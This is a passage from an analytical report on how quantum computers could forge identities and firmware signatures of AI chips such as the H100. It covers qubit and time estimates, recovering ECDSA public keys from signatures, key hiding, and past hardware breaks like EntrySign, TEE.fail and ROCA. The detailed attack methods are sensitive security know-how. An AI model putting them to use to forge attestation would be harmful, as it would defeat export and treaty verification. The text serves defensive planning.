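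Gershteyn and Alber quote Google's view that a curve with 381-bit coordinates, which Ethereum uses, would need only a somewhat larger machine than Bitcoin's curve. Private keys on the 381-bit curve are about 255 bits long, so an attack on P-384 would need more steps, but the comparison partly supports the idea that working with 384-bit numbers doesn't require a completely different machine.

For RSA-3072, Gidney counted 2,043 logical qubits, a figure listed by Żarski and colleagues, but did not estimate the physical qubits or the running time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, give the textbook rule that the number of gates needed for factoring grows with the cube of the key length. By that rule, Gidney's 6.5 billion gates for RSA-2048 become about 22 billion for RSA-3072, and his four to five days become about 16 days.

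The table applies the same multipliers to the estimates for superconducting and cat qubits, on the assumption that the number of physical qubits grows in proportion to the number of logical qubits. Longer calculations also need slightly stronger error correction, so the actual numbers would be somewhat higher.

| Key | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 | Superconducting | About 750,000 | 55–76 minutes |
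| RSA-3072 | Superconducting | About 1.3 million | About 16 days |
| P-384 | Cat qubits | About 44,000 | About 3 hours |
| RSA-3072 | Cat qubits | About 33,000 | About 11 days |

Quantum computers would probably break P-384 before RSA-3072. On superconducting hardware, P-384 requires a smaller machine, which has to run without a serious error for about an hour, compared with 40 hours for each run against RSA-3072. Estimates for neutral-atom hardware also support this order, with a few days for a 256-bit curve and seven months for RSA-2048 on machines of equal size.

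The order is less certain on cat qubits, where RSA-3072 takes longer but needs fewer qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues designed their machine around RSA and reused its parts for the elliptic curve, so they describe the elliptic-curve figures as upper limits. RSA circuits are also improving quickly. Applying the cubic rule to the November design by Li and colleagues gives about 3.3 billion gates for RSA-3072, only 11 to 15 times as many as P-384 needs.

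If quantum computers break P-384 before RSA-3072, attackers will be able to forge some chip identities before they can forge GPU firmware. The interval could be short, because a machine large enough to break P-384 would have more than half the qubits needed to break RSA-3072.

### One manufacturer key or 100,000 device keys

At 10 minutes a key, one quantum computer would need about 694 days to recover the device identity keys of 100,000 chips. At IonQ's 25.7 days a key, it would need about 7,000 years, even if every attempt succeeded.

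Both rates are for a 256-bit curve. Breaking a P-384 key takes about 3.2 times as many gates, which raises the time to about six years on the fast machine and 22,000 years on the slow one.

The rate of 10 minutes a key also depends on precomputation. About half of the elliptic-curve attack involves only the curve's starting point $G$, which is the same for every key on that curve. Babbush and colleagues note that an attacker can do this half in advance and then break a new key in 9 to 12 minutes. This saves no time across a fleet if the machine has to repeat the first half before each key, but a technique called state reuse lets it do the first half once and then break several keys in a row. Breaking nine keys this way takes 10 half-calculations instead of 18, so the average for Google's faster circuit drops from 18 minutes a key to 10. Without state reuse, breaking 100,000 keys would take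 3 to 4.5 years on a 256-bit curve and 10 to 15 years on P-384.

Attackers can further reduce the number of gates needed per key by merging the division steps of several attacks. In an earlier design by the researcher Daniel Litinski, merging and state reuse together cut that number from about 200 million to 50 million. But merging takes many more qubits. Nine merged attacks need about 27,000 logical qubits, enough to run 18 copies of Google's faster circuit side by side instead.

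An attack on a fleet of chips speeds up in direct proportion to the number of quantum computers, because each machine can work on its own keys. The gain is smaller when machines work together on a single key. Babbush and colleagues cite a calculation in which 11 machines break one key 6.5 times faster than one machine does. At about 32 minutes a key, a hundred fast machines working separately would break 100,000 P-384 keys in 22 days, but a hundred of IonQ's machines would need more than 200 years.

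Breaking a manufacturer certificate key takes only one calculation. The fast machine would need about an hour if the key uses P-384 and about 16 days if it uses RSA-3072. IonQ's machine would need about 81 days for P-384. NVIDIA has not published which algorithm the H100's manufacturer keys use, but by any of these estimates, an attacker could start creating phantom chips within a few months of getting the machine.

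An enrolment list forces the attacker to break individual device keys, so it protects much better against slow quantum computers than against fast ones. In the earlier example, the owner had to impersonate 100 missing chips. Breaking their P-384 keys would take about 22 years on IonQ's machine but four or five days on Google's. To remove the computing cap as well, the owner would need to break all 1,000 device keys and the firmware-signing key, which would take Google's machine about two months.

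If forged firmware can copy identity keys, an attacker who controls a large fleet may need less quantum computing time to break the firmware-signing key than to break the device keys one by one. Breaking an RSA-3072 signing key would take about 16 days. In that time, the quantum computer could break only 300 to 700 P-384 device keys, depending on whether it can reuse its state.

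## Whether keeping device public keys unpublished buys time

An attacker needs a device's public identity key to start computing the private one. If only the chip and its verifier had the public key, even the fastest quantum computer could not derive the private key. Hiding public keys would be especially useful for chips like the H100, whose identity key is in fuses and cannot be replaced.

### The case for hiding a key behind its hash

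Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves works with combinations $xG + yQ$, so the attacker has to put the public key $Q$ into the circuit at the start. An attacker who had only a hash of $Q$ would first have to search for the matching key with Grover's algorithm. Gershteyn and Alber cite an estimate that such a search against SHA-256 would take about $2^{166}$ logical-qubit cycles, far more than any foreseeable machine could run.

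The hash is still enough to identify the chip, because an enrolment list can store hashes instead of keys. Hiding the public key would also protect the chip's identity from any other attack that starts from that key, including a better attack using ordinary computers.

Without an enrolment list, hiding device keys would achieve little, because an attacker could break a manufacturer certificate key and forge certificates instead.

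### Where a device public key appears

Every device identity certificate contains the device's full public key, and an H100 sends this certificate to the verifier during attestation. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card returns its complete certificate chain in response to GET_CERTIFICATE, a command in the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard for authenticating hardware. Any host that can send this command can therefore collect the card's public keys.

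People who rent GPUs may be able to collect public keys too. In Gu and colleagues' H100 experiments, the verifier ran inside the virtual machine and retrieved the identity certificate from the GPU. If a cloud service uses the same arrangement, a customer could rent a GPU for an hour and keep a copy of its public key.

NVIDIA keeps its own copies and supplies certificates through its Device Identity Service, but its H100 white paper does not explain how NVIDIA restricts access to that service. A remote verifier also receives the GPU's certificate with each report, so a service that checks 100,000 GPUs could collect 100,000 public keys unless it discarded them.

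### Recovering the key from a signature

Withholding the certificates would not be enough to keep the public key secret if the chip signs with ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve signature scheme. Anyone with a signature and the message it covers can calculate the signer's public key on an ordinary computer. SECG's *SEC 1 Ver. 2.0*, an industry standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, includes this procedure, and Ethereum uses it. *ECDSA signatures (and why you should avoid them)* explains that Ethereum's verifiers have only a hash of the account's public key, so they recover the possible keys from the signature and look for one that matches the hash.

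To sign a message with hash value $z$, the signer picks a random number $k$ and computes the point $R = kG$. The signature is a pair of numbers, $r$ and $s$. The first is the x-coordinate of $R$, and the second is $s = k^{-1}(z + rd)$, where $d$ is the private key. All this arithmetic is modulo the order of $G$, the number of times $G$ must be added to itself before the sums start to repeat. Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $sk = z + rd$, and multiplying by $G$ turns this into $sR = zG + rQ$. Solving for the public key gives

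$$Q = r^{-1}(sR - zG).$$

The signature contains only the x-coordinate of $R$, which $-R$ shares, so the formula produces two candidate keys. In rare cases it produces four, because two different x-coordinates can reduce to the same value modulo the order of $G$.

The curve $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2 \bmod 17$, with $G = (5,1)$ of order 19, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the signature is $r = 10$, $s = 6$ on the hash value $z = 5$. The two points with x-coordinate 10 are $(10,6)$ and $(10,11)$. The first matches $(r, s)$ only by coincidence. Since $10 \times 2 = 20$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 19, $r^{-1}$ is 2. The calculation goes as follows.

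| Possible $R$ | $6R$ | $6R - 5G$ | $Q = 2(6R - 5G)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,6)$ | $(5,16)$ | $(16,4)$ | $(0,6)$ |
| $(10,11)$ | $(5,1)$ | $(3,16)$ | $(13,10)$ |

The signature is valid under either key, so the signer's key can't be identified from it alone. A second signature is normally enough to identify it. If the same signer produces $(6,7)$ on the hash value 10, the formula gives $(0,6)$ and $(3,16)$. Only $(0,6)$ appears both times, so it is the public key, and the private key is 7 because $7G = (0,6)$. On a full-size curve, the wrong candidates from two different messages have a negligible chance of matching.

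An attacker with a single signature would still need only one quantum calculation. The two candidate public keys always add up to $-2r^{-1}zG$, so finding the private key for one gives the other by subtraction. In the example, the two private keys must add up to 18, modulo 19, so an attacker who broke $(13,10)$ and found 11 would know that the other key was 7. The attacker could then use a hash of the real public key to tell which private key to use.

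On the H100, the permanent identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key. If that signature uses ECDSA, as the 384-bit elliptic-curve key suggests, anyone who has the attestation certificate can recover the public identity key, so NVIDIA could not hide it just by withholding the certificate that contains it. If the reports also carry ECDSA signatures, they would reveal the public attestation key in the same way. An attacker who broke that key could sign reports until the next firmware change replaced it.

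Some signature schemes prevent recovery. Ed25519, a widely used scheme on a 256-bit curve, hashes the signer's public key $A$ together with the message $M$ and the random point $R$. The verifier checks that

$$SB = R + H(R, A, M)\,A,$$

where $B$ is the curve's fixed starting point and $S$ is part of the signature. Solving for $A$ would require the value of the hash, which depends on $A$ itself. Someone with a list of public keys could test each one against the signature, but someone without such a list could not work out the key. Ed25519 would not hide a key that also appeared in a certificate, however, and NVIDIA's documents for its switch trays specify ECDSA.

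### Who could still get the key

Keeping public keys unpublished works best against an outsider who has no access to the chip, its server or the verifier. But an outsider who wants to run a fake secure cloud needs only one acceptable chip identity. They could buy a GPU, read its certificate and break the key it contains, unless customers insisted on chips from a particular data centre. An outsider could also record encrypted traffic between a data centre and its verifier. If only an elliptic-curve key exchange protected that traffic, a quantum computer could later decrypt it and expose the certificates inside. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* (2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

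Cloud hosts can get the public keys much more easily, because confidential computing doesn't keep a GPU's identity secret. Gu and colleagues assume that a malicious host can move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, so it could attach the GPU to its own virtual machine and request the certificate containing the key.

A chip's owner can make the same request, and could save every certificate on the day the chips arrived, years before a suitable quantum computer existed. The public keys of 100,000 chips, at 96 bytes each, would fit in about 10 megabytes. If NVIDIA later restricted access to the certificates, it could not take back the saved copies. Hiding the identity keys now in use would therefore fail against owners, and export controls and treaties most need it to work against them.

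Someone who stole the verifier's database could get the public keys of a whole fleet without touching any of the chips. The verifier can reduce this risk by storing hashes of the public keys and deleting the certificates and reports after checking them. But a regulator may need old reports as evidence, and each signed report could reveal a public key. Encrypting the archived reports with a symmetric cipher would protect them from an outside thief, but not from an employee who could decrypt them.

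### Keys that everyone needs

Manufacturers cannot hide firmware-signing keys that are already in use. NVIDIA, for example, distributes its RSA-3072 public key with its drivers.

A manufacturer designing a new chip could store the full public key inside the chip and leave it out of the files, but two signed images might still reveal it. An RSA signature $s$ on a hash $h$ satisfies $s^e \bmod n = h$, so $s^e - h$ is a multiple of $n$. In the earlier RSA example, where $n = 33$ and $e = 3$, the signature on 4 is 16 and the signature on 5 is 14. This gives $16^3 - 4 = 4{,}092$ and $14^3 - 5 = 2{,}739$, and their greatest common divisor is 33, which is $n$. With RSA-3072 and the usual exponent of 65,537, each number would fill about 25 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can handle. This method fails if the signature format adds random data before signing.

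A manufacturer can, however, keep the public key of an unused spare secret, because a chip can recognise the key by a hash stored in its fuses. Caliptra's design supports several hashed keys, so a manufacturer could hold one back. But the first firmware release signed with the spare would reveal its public key and expose it to the same attack.

Manufacturer certificate keys are at least as exposed. Verifiers need their public keys to check the certificate chain, and NVIDIA publishes several of them for its switch trays. If the factory signed device certificates with ECDSA, anyone with two certificates signed by the same key could work out its public key, even if NVIDIA removed that key's own certificate from the web.

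### Bitcoin addresses and the December 2026 warning

Bitcoin already hides many public keys behind hashes. Its earliest addresses put the owner's public key on the blockchain, the public record of transactions. A later type records only a hash of the key, and the owner reveals the key when spending the coins. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that 65% to 70% of bitcoins are at hashed addresses that their owners have never reused. About 30% have exposed keys, mostly because owners received or kept coins at an address after spending from it.

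A hidden Bitcoin key has to resist attack only briefly after it is revealed. The owner reveals it by announcing a transaction, which the network takes about ten minutes on average to add to the blockchain. If the transaction moves the whole balance to a new address, the old key then controls no money. Babbush and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, a fast quantum computer prepared in advance and needing nine minutes per key would have a slightly less than 41% chance of finding the key before the transaction is recorded. For Litecoin, a similar currency that records transactions every two and a half minutes, they put the chance below 3%. Machines that use trapped ions or neutral atoms would probably be too slow to succeed at all.

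Babbush and colleagues argue that if the first code-breaking computers are slow, the first response should be to stop reusing public keys and expose them as little as possible. Users could do this sooner than a whole network could change its signature scheme. But Babbush and colleagues treat it as a temporary measure and still recommend a full move to post-quantum cryptography.

A chip's identity key is much more like a reused Bitcoin address. A chip that reports daily for five years uses the same permanent identity in about 1,825 reports, and the first one exposes its public key. Because the key stays valid, an attacker can spend a month breaking it rather than ten minutes.

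Bitcoin also gave up some of this protection in 2021, when its Taproot upgrade added an address type that puts a usable public key back on the blockchain. Babbush and colleagues call this a security regression. BIP-360, a draft proposal, would create a similar address type that doesn't expose the key.

Advice to hide keys became more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not identify the affected systems. They judged that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

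Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher and co-author of the Google estimate for breaking a 256-bit curve, responded the next day. In a post reproduced by The Block, he told companies that hold large amounts of cryptocurrency to use a fresh address after every payment. To guard against theft by employees, he advised them to treat public keys as "sensitive material, not unlike private keys". His advice about public keys would also suit a chip verifier worried about employees with access to its records.

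Drake suspected that an AI model had found a faster way to break elliptic curves on ordinary computers, but he called his account of the attack speculation. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Drake raised the possibility of an attack that takes about $2^{n/3}$ steps on an $n$-bit curve. Breaking a 256-bit key would then take about $2^{85}$ steps, while a 384-bit key like the H100's would still take $2^{128}$. Even if that guess were right, it would give Bitcoin's users more reason to hide their keys than it would give the H100's owners.

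CBS News reported that the NSA also advised operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately. Isolation would help a data centre keep outsiders from reading its chips' certificates, but the data centre could still read them itself.

### What would make hiding work

A chip could keep the public key of a reserve key pair hidden from everyone, including its owner. It would generate the pair internally, reveal only a hash of the reserve public key, and sign that hash with its current identity key. A verifier could trust this signature as long as nobody could yet forge it, and would add the hash to its enrolment list. Years later, when the old identity key was no longer safe, the chip would switch to the reserve pair. Before then, the owner couldn't obtain the reserve public key by requesting a certificate or collecting reports.

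The chip must derive the reserve key from a secret that an attacker could not calculate from the old identity key. Gu and colleagues don't explain whether the fused secret behind the H100's attestation key is separate from its identity key. If the two are the same, an attacker who broke the identity key could also derive a reserve key produced the same way as the attestation key. NVIDIA would also have to write firmware to create and protect the reserve key, and an attacker who later forged a firmware signature might be able to bypass that protection.

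Single-use keys would provide much stronger protection than one reserve key. A chip could enrol 1,825 public-key hashes, enough for one new key each day for five years. It would reveal each public key only when answering the verifier, which would accept that key only once. By the time an attacker had broken the key, it would be useless for any new report. With 48-byte hashes, the list would take about 88 kilobytes per chip, or nearly 9 gigabytes for 100,000 chips. The verifier would still need a trusted record of when each report arrived, to guard against backdated ones.

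If a firmware update can add all this, it may also be able to add a post-quantum identity key, which the verifier could enrol openly. Reserve elliptic-curve keys therefore make most sense for chips that have a suitable hidden secret but lack the memory or software support for post-quantum signatures.

Encryption could keep a chip's public key hidden even after the chip starts using it. The chip would encrypt its certificates and reports before they left the hardware, so the host would pass on data it could not read. Babbush and colleagues suggest something similar for cryptocurrencies, where users would send transactions privately so that attackers could not see the public key in time. The chip would also have to refuse ordinary certificate requests, and the encryption would need to be quantum-resistant so that nobody could record the data and decrypt it later.

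The H100's existing encrypted connection is not enough to keep device public keys hidden, because it runs between the GPU and the driver, and the software that receives the certificates can read them. Better encryption would not protect a key that the owner has already copied.

The verifier would have to check reports itself and never release the public keys. It could share only the results, protected by post-quantum signatures. But if the chip and verifier can share a secret safely, they could instead use a symmetric authentication code, which Shor's algorithm does not break. One advantage of hidden public keys is that a thief who steals them still needs a quantum computer to forge reports, whereas stolen symmetric secrets would allow forgery at once.

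### The cost to independent verification

If a verifier is closed, everyone except its operator has to trust its answers. A cloud customer could no longer check a GPU with their own software, as Gu and colleagues did, and would have to accept a pass or fail from NVIDIA. The loss would be more serious in an agreement between rival states. China, for example, would have little reason to trust an American company's count of American chips if the company kept the evidence secret.

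Several verifiers could each receive and check the encrypted reports, but every added verifier would be another place the keys could leak from. A closed verifier could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, the technique Google used to support its estimate without releasing its circuit. The proof could show that a batch of reports had valid signatures from keys whose hashes were on an agreed list, without revealing the keys. It would have to resist quantum attack, and it would not prove that what the chips' firmware reported was true. Outsiders would also need some other check when chips were added to the original list, so that they could trust it.

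### How much time hiding could buy

If the owner of an H100 has saved its certificate, hiding the key now would not delay that owner. It could delay an outsider until they obtained a certificate, a readable report or the verifier's records, but nobody can predict how long that would take. Renting the GPU would end the delay the same day.

A reserve key would remain safe until its first use, even if quantum computers had been breaking other keys for years. After that, the time needed to break it would depend on the machine. Google's superconducting design would need roughly an hour to break a P-384 key, or about half that if it had completed the first part of the calculation in advance. IonQ's slower design would need about 81 days. Chips that switched to a new enrolled key every month could therefore replace each key before one IonQ machine broke it, but perhaps not before a group of them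 working together on the same key did. Monthly changes would be far too slow against Google's design.

Operators might also wait too long before switching to the reserve keys. Babbush and colleagues think the first sign of a code-breaking quantum computer could be stolen cryptocurrency, not a public announcement. But a government that wanted to forge chip identities would have good reason not to steal cryptocurrency, because the theft could alert operators. Gershteyn and Alber are 80% confident that such a computer will arrive between about 2032 and 2060, so many chips now in service may be retired before they need a reserve key.

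## What earlier forgeries without a quantum computer showed

Researchers have already forged firmware signatures and processor identities with ordinary equipment by exploiting mistakes in particular products. The manufacturers' responses give some idea of how long it takes to restore trust in hardware already in service, and who has to do the work.

The best-documented cases involve smart cards and the main processors (CPUs) of servers, not AI accelerators. But a broken CPU can undermine GPU attestation too. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential computing needs a CPU with similar protection, such as AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX.

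### EntrySign: forged microcode for AMD processors

Microcode is code inside a CPU that controls how the CPU carries out instructions. AMD issues patches for its microcode, and its CPUs should load only patches with a valid AMD signature. On 25 September 2024, Google told AMD that Google researchers had bypassed this check by forging signatures for patches they wrote themselves. The researchers later named the flaw EntrySign.

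The researchers exploited a flaw in how the CPU reduces a patch to a short value before checking its signature. They did not break RSA, which AMD uses for these signatures. To compute the short value, AMD had used a message authentication code instead of a secure hash function. Such a code protects against forgery only while its key stays secret, and every CPU had to contain the key to run the check. According to Google's explanation, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), AMD kept the same key from its first generation of Zen processors until at least the fourth. The key from one old CPU was therefore enough to forge patches for several generations.

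An attacker needs administrator access to the server, which a cloud company has on every machine it owns. AMD acknowledged that a malicious patch could remove the protection from virtual machines running under SEV-SNP, the newest form of SEV. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) adds that such a patch could make the CPU execute ordinary instructions incorrectly.

Google's first advisory, reproduced by the security site Openwall (2025), listed four generations of AMD's Zen CPUs as affected, including EPYC server processors from the 7001 to the 9004 series. AMD added the fifth generation two months later.

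### How AMD repaired the flaw

AMD replaced the faulty step with a secure hash function. It also updated the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, so that the new check was in place before the main cores could load a tampered patch. AMD gave its customers the fix confidentially on 17 December 2024, 83 days after Google's report. In January, the computer maker ASUS mentioned the flaw on a download page. It deleted the mention within a day or so, but security researchers had already seen it. Google and AMD disclosed the flaw publicly on 3 February 2025, and Google released the full details a month later.

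The repair took much longer to reach every product. AMD planned to release it for fifth-generation server processors in April 2025 and for one line of embedded processors in May. The server maker MiTAC published its own advisory, *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), in June, when AMD had still received no reports of real attacks. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), from April, explains that an operating-system update cannot completely fix the flaw. The owner also needs new start-up firmware from the equipment maker.

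Cloud customers could not see whether the cloud company had installed the repair. AMD addressed this with attestation, which lets customers confirm the repair and reject servers without it. Some servers needed another firmware update before they could report the repair through attestation. Restoring trust therefore required work by AMD, the equipment makers, the data-centre operators and the customers, who had to insist on the new version.

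### When a server can lie about its version

A version check is useful only if an attacker cannot pass off old firmware as new. In AMD's earlier design, one permanent key signed the reports for every firmware version. An attacker could reinstall old, flawed firmware, steal the key and then claim to be running any version.

SEV-SNP gives each version a different signing key instead. Boot code starts with a secret seed $u$, unique to the processor, and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer versions. With only three versions, version 3 would receive $H(u)$, version 2 would receive $H(H(u))$ and version 1 would receive $H(H(H(u)))$. Anyone with version 3's secret can compute version 1's by hashing it twice more, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 3's secret from version 1's.

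This protection fails if someone obtains the seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors using software alone. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw in the read-only boot code, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They then used fuses that AMD had protected against reading but not writing. With the seed, an attacker can sign a valid report for any firmware version, so a Milan server without the EntrySign repair could appear to have it.

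Shen and Qin reported the first flaw to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May and then published a security notice. Shen and Qin reported the second flaw on 8 April. AMD replied three weeks later that no action was necessary, because an attacker would have to use the first flaw beforehand, and that flaw exploited a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. But AMD cannot change the read-only code on processors it has sold. Reinstalling official firmware protects an owner who fears that someone tampered with the server before delivery, but not a customer who distrusts the owner.

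For future chips, Shen and Qin suggest deriving the signing key from the firmware's contents, as DICE does, instead of just its version number. AMD would lose some flexibility, since it could no longer issue several firmware releases under one version number or let a newer version produce reports for an older one.

### The MSI key leak

A thief who has the manufacturer's private key can forge signatures without finding a flaw in the signature check. In 2023, ransomware attackers broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published stolen files. The firmware-security company Binarly reported that the files included firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and, for 116 products, keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot.

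MSI could replace its ordinary update-signing keys by releasing new firmware. However, Boot Guard checks the computer maker's key against a hash stored in permanent fuses, so new Boot Guard keys would protect new models but not the machines MSI had already sold. MSI told its customers to download firmware only from its official website, which helps people who want genuine firmware but doesn't stop an owner from deliberately installing a forged version.

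AMD's equivalent, Platform Secure Boot, has the same limitation. Shen and Qin explain that its fuses also tie the processor to one maker's motherboards. Most motherboard makers leave the feature off.

### TEE.fail: stolen CPU identities and borrowed GPU reports

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the protected part of a processor in which confidential computing takes place. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from such environments on recent Intel server CPUs. They built a device that sits between the memory and the motherboard and records encrypted data as it passes. These CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the recordings reveal patterns. They spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts, while an earlier study had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000.

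A single signing operation gave researchers the key that an Intel CPU uses to certify its attestation keys. The machine had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's service rated it fully trusted. The researchers could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for computers with no protection. Flashbots notes that an attack like this needs only a small amount of secret data, so limiting how much data can leave a machine would not prevent it.

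Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They took a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, and both passed while running without any TEE protection. Both applications used software called dstack, which relied on Intel's attestation. The forged CPU report presumably served as evidence that the GPU was connected to the computer, so nothing exposed the substitution. A customer can therefore receive an accurate GPU report and still be wrong about which machine is doing the work.

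One compromised key can also affect a whole network. All the machines participating in Secret, a blockchain system intended to keep transactions private, shared the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking one machine, without needing to forge an attestation.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it will not provide a fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) on attacks against its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change how the memory encryption works.

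New hardware could encrypt the same data differently each time, as an older Intel design for personal computers did. But Intel has discontinued that design, partly because it was slow, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic. Services that rely on attestation have had to add their own checks instead. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have started to verify that a CPU is in a reputable data centre or to accept only individual CPUs on an approved list.

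### ROCA: private keys computed from public ones

The ROCA flaw is the closest precedent for a quantum attack on identity keys, because the attacker needs only the public key. It affected chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, which many companies built into smart cards, security tokens and TPMs. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* traces the problem to a shortcut for finding RSA primes quickly on a smart card. The primes from Infineon's software had a hidden structure that made it practical to factor the public key on ordinary computers. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' account, appeared on 16 October 2017.

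Estonia had the most to lose because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. About 760,000 of those cards had weak keys, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017). The discoverers privately warned the government on 30 August. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that Estonia kept issuing vulnerable cards until 25 October. On 3 November, 65 days after the warning, it suspended the affected cards and began a national programme to give them new certificates, with elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA keys.

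Estimates of the attack's cost fell quickly. CERT-EU reported an improved method that was more than ten times faster in some cases. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) calculated that an attacker could have forged 30,000 votes, enough to change the result of Estonia's 2015 election, for €30 million to €60 million, or €1,000 to €2,000 per key. A hostile government could afford that. An earlier statement about the cards had called large-scale fraud inconceivable because of the cost.

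Estonia was one of many places with weak keys. Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017) reported that cards from Gemalto were vulnerable and that researchers had found signs of the flaw in Slovak and Spanish identity cards. The flaw also affected several TPM models in computers from various makers. Each maker or government had to organise its own repair.

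### Repairs that would not survive a quantum break

The table compares each repair with what it would achieve against an attacker who has a quantum computer.

| Case | Main repair or response | Effect against a quantum attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | A secure hash function, with the same kind of signature | None; the attacker could sign patches with AMD's own RSA key |
| MSI leak | New signing keys where the hardware allows them | Lasting only if the new keys are post-quantum |
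| TEE.fail | Location checks and lists of approved CPUs | Stops phantom chips but not impersonation of a listed CPU |
| ROCA | Elliptic-curve keys in place of weak RSA keys | None; Shor's algorithm breaks both |

AMD and Estonia could make their repairs because their existing hardware could run a secure replacement algorithm. Estonia's cards, for example, already supported elliptic-curve cryptography. To be repaired the same way, an AI chip would need to support a post-quantum algorithm, and no public document shows that the H100 does.

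AMD also needed a trustworthy way to deliver the repair. EntrySign had broken the check on microcode but not the check on the Secure Processor's firmware, so AMD could use the firmware check to fix the microcode check. A quantum attacker with the signing keys for both could sign their own updates, and a server could not cryptographically distinguish these from AMD's. The manufacturer would have to install a post-quantum check while its old signature was still reliable.

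Revocation worked for ROCA because only some RSA keys were weak, and anyone could identify them quickly. A government could suspend the cards that used those keys and leave the rest alone. A quantum computer would threaten every RSA and elliptic-curve key of a given size, so all of them would have to be revoked. Replacing keys would also be harder for chips than for people. A citizen whose card has been suspended can prove their identity with a passport, but a verifier would have to inspect a chip or check it against an enrolment list.

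The lists of approved CPUs that services adopted after TEE.fail would also give less protection against a quantum attack, because guarding the building that houses a CPU does not prevent such an attack.

AMD's versioned keys would still help a little against a quantum computer. The key that signs SEV-SNP reports is an elliptic-curve key, so a quantum computer could recover it from its certificate. The attacker would get the key for one firmware version but not the seed, because Shor's algorithm does not reverse hashes. After the next update, the attacker would have to run the calculation again. By contrast, someone who had extracted the seed from a Milan processor could compute the key for every later version. The H100's identity key is permanent, so a firmware update would not force an attacker to recover it again.

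Chuang and colleagues' use of a borrowed GPU report also means that post-quantum keys on the GPU alone would not be enough. If the CPU still signed its reports with an elliptic-curve key, an attacker could forge the CPU's report and attach a genuine one from someone else's GPU. Manufacturers would have to replace the signatures on both the CPU and the GPU in a server that relies on the two reports.

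### How much warning there would be

AMD took 83 days to supply its first repair for EntrySign, and Estonia took 65 days to suspend its cards. Both had a private warning and a well-understood replacement. Post-quantum signatures would probably take longer to add to deployed chips because they are larger and need new code in several layers of firmware. But manufacturers know years in advance that a large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves, so unlike AMD and Infineon, they can design and test the replacement now.

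Defenders should not expect to see forgeries before they learn that forgery is possible. AMD had no reports of EntrySign attacks, but a forged patch that passes the signature check may leave no obvious sign. The cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2017) points out that a paper from August 2016 had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, more than a year before the discoverers of the ROCA flaw published it. The blog's best guess was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and had been quietly using it.

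## Which signatures official guidance replaces first

The US government has told the operators of its most sensitive systems to replace firmware signatures before most other cryptography. For other federal systems, it prioritizes encryption over all signatures. Neither set of rules gives device identity keys a separate deadline.

### CNSA 2.0 and the early dates for firmware

In September 2022, the NSA published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0, a list of the algorithms allowed in US national security systems, which are mainly military, intelligence and classified systems. The guide *CNSA 2.0* (2026) lists when the new algorithms should become the default for each type of product and when they become compulsory. For software and firmware signing, the dates are 2025 and 2030. For operating systems, web servers and cloud services, the new algorithms become compulsory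 in 2033. Large certificate systems and devices with little computing power have the latest pair of dates, 2030 and 2033.

Firmware signatures come early in the transition because a device may never be able to change the signature check it shipped with. The guide gives the example of a router installed in 2025 that can check only elliptic-curve signatures and is still running in 2040.

For firmware, the NSA accepts ML-DSA-87 but prefers two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS. Approved products that use these schemes went on sale earlier than those that use ML-DSA-87, and cryptographers understand the schemes' security well.

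LMS builds signatures from chains of hashes. The signer picks a random secret, hashes it 15 times and publishes the last value. To sign the hexadecimal digit 9, the signer reveals the value after nine hashes, and the verifier hashes that value six more times and checks that the result matches the published one. Signing a whole firmware hash takes one chain for each digit, plus a few chains to sign a checksum that falls when any digit rises. A forger could hash a revealed value forward to change a 9 into an A, but would then have to run a checksum chain backwards, which neither an ordinary computer nor Shor's algorithm can do.

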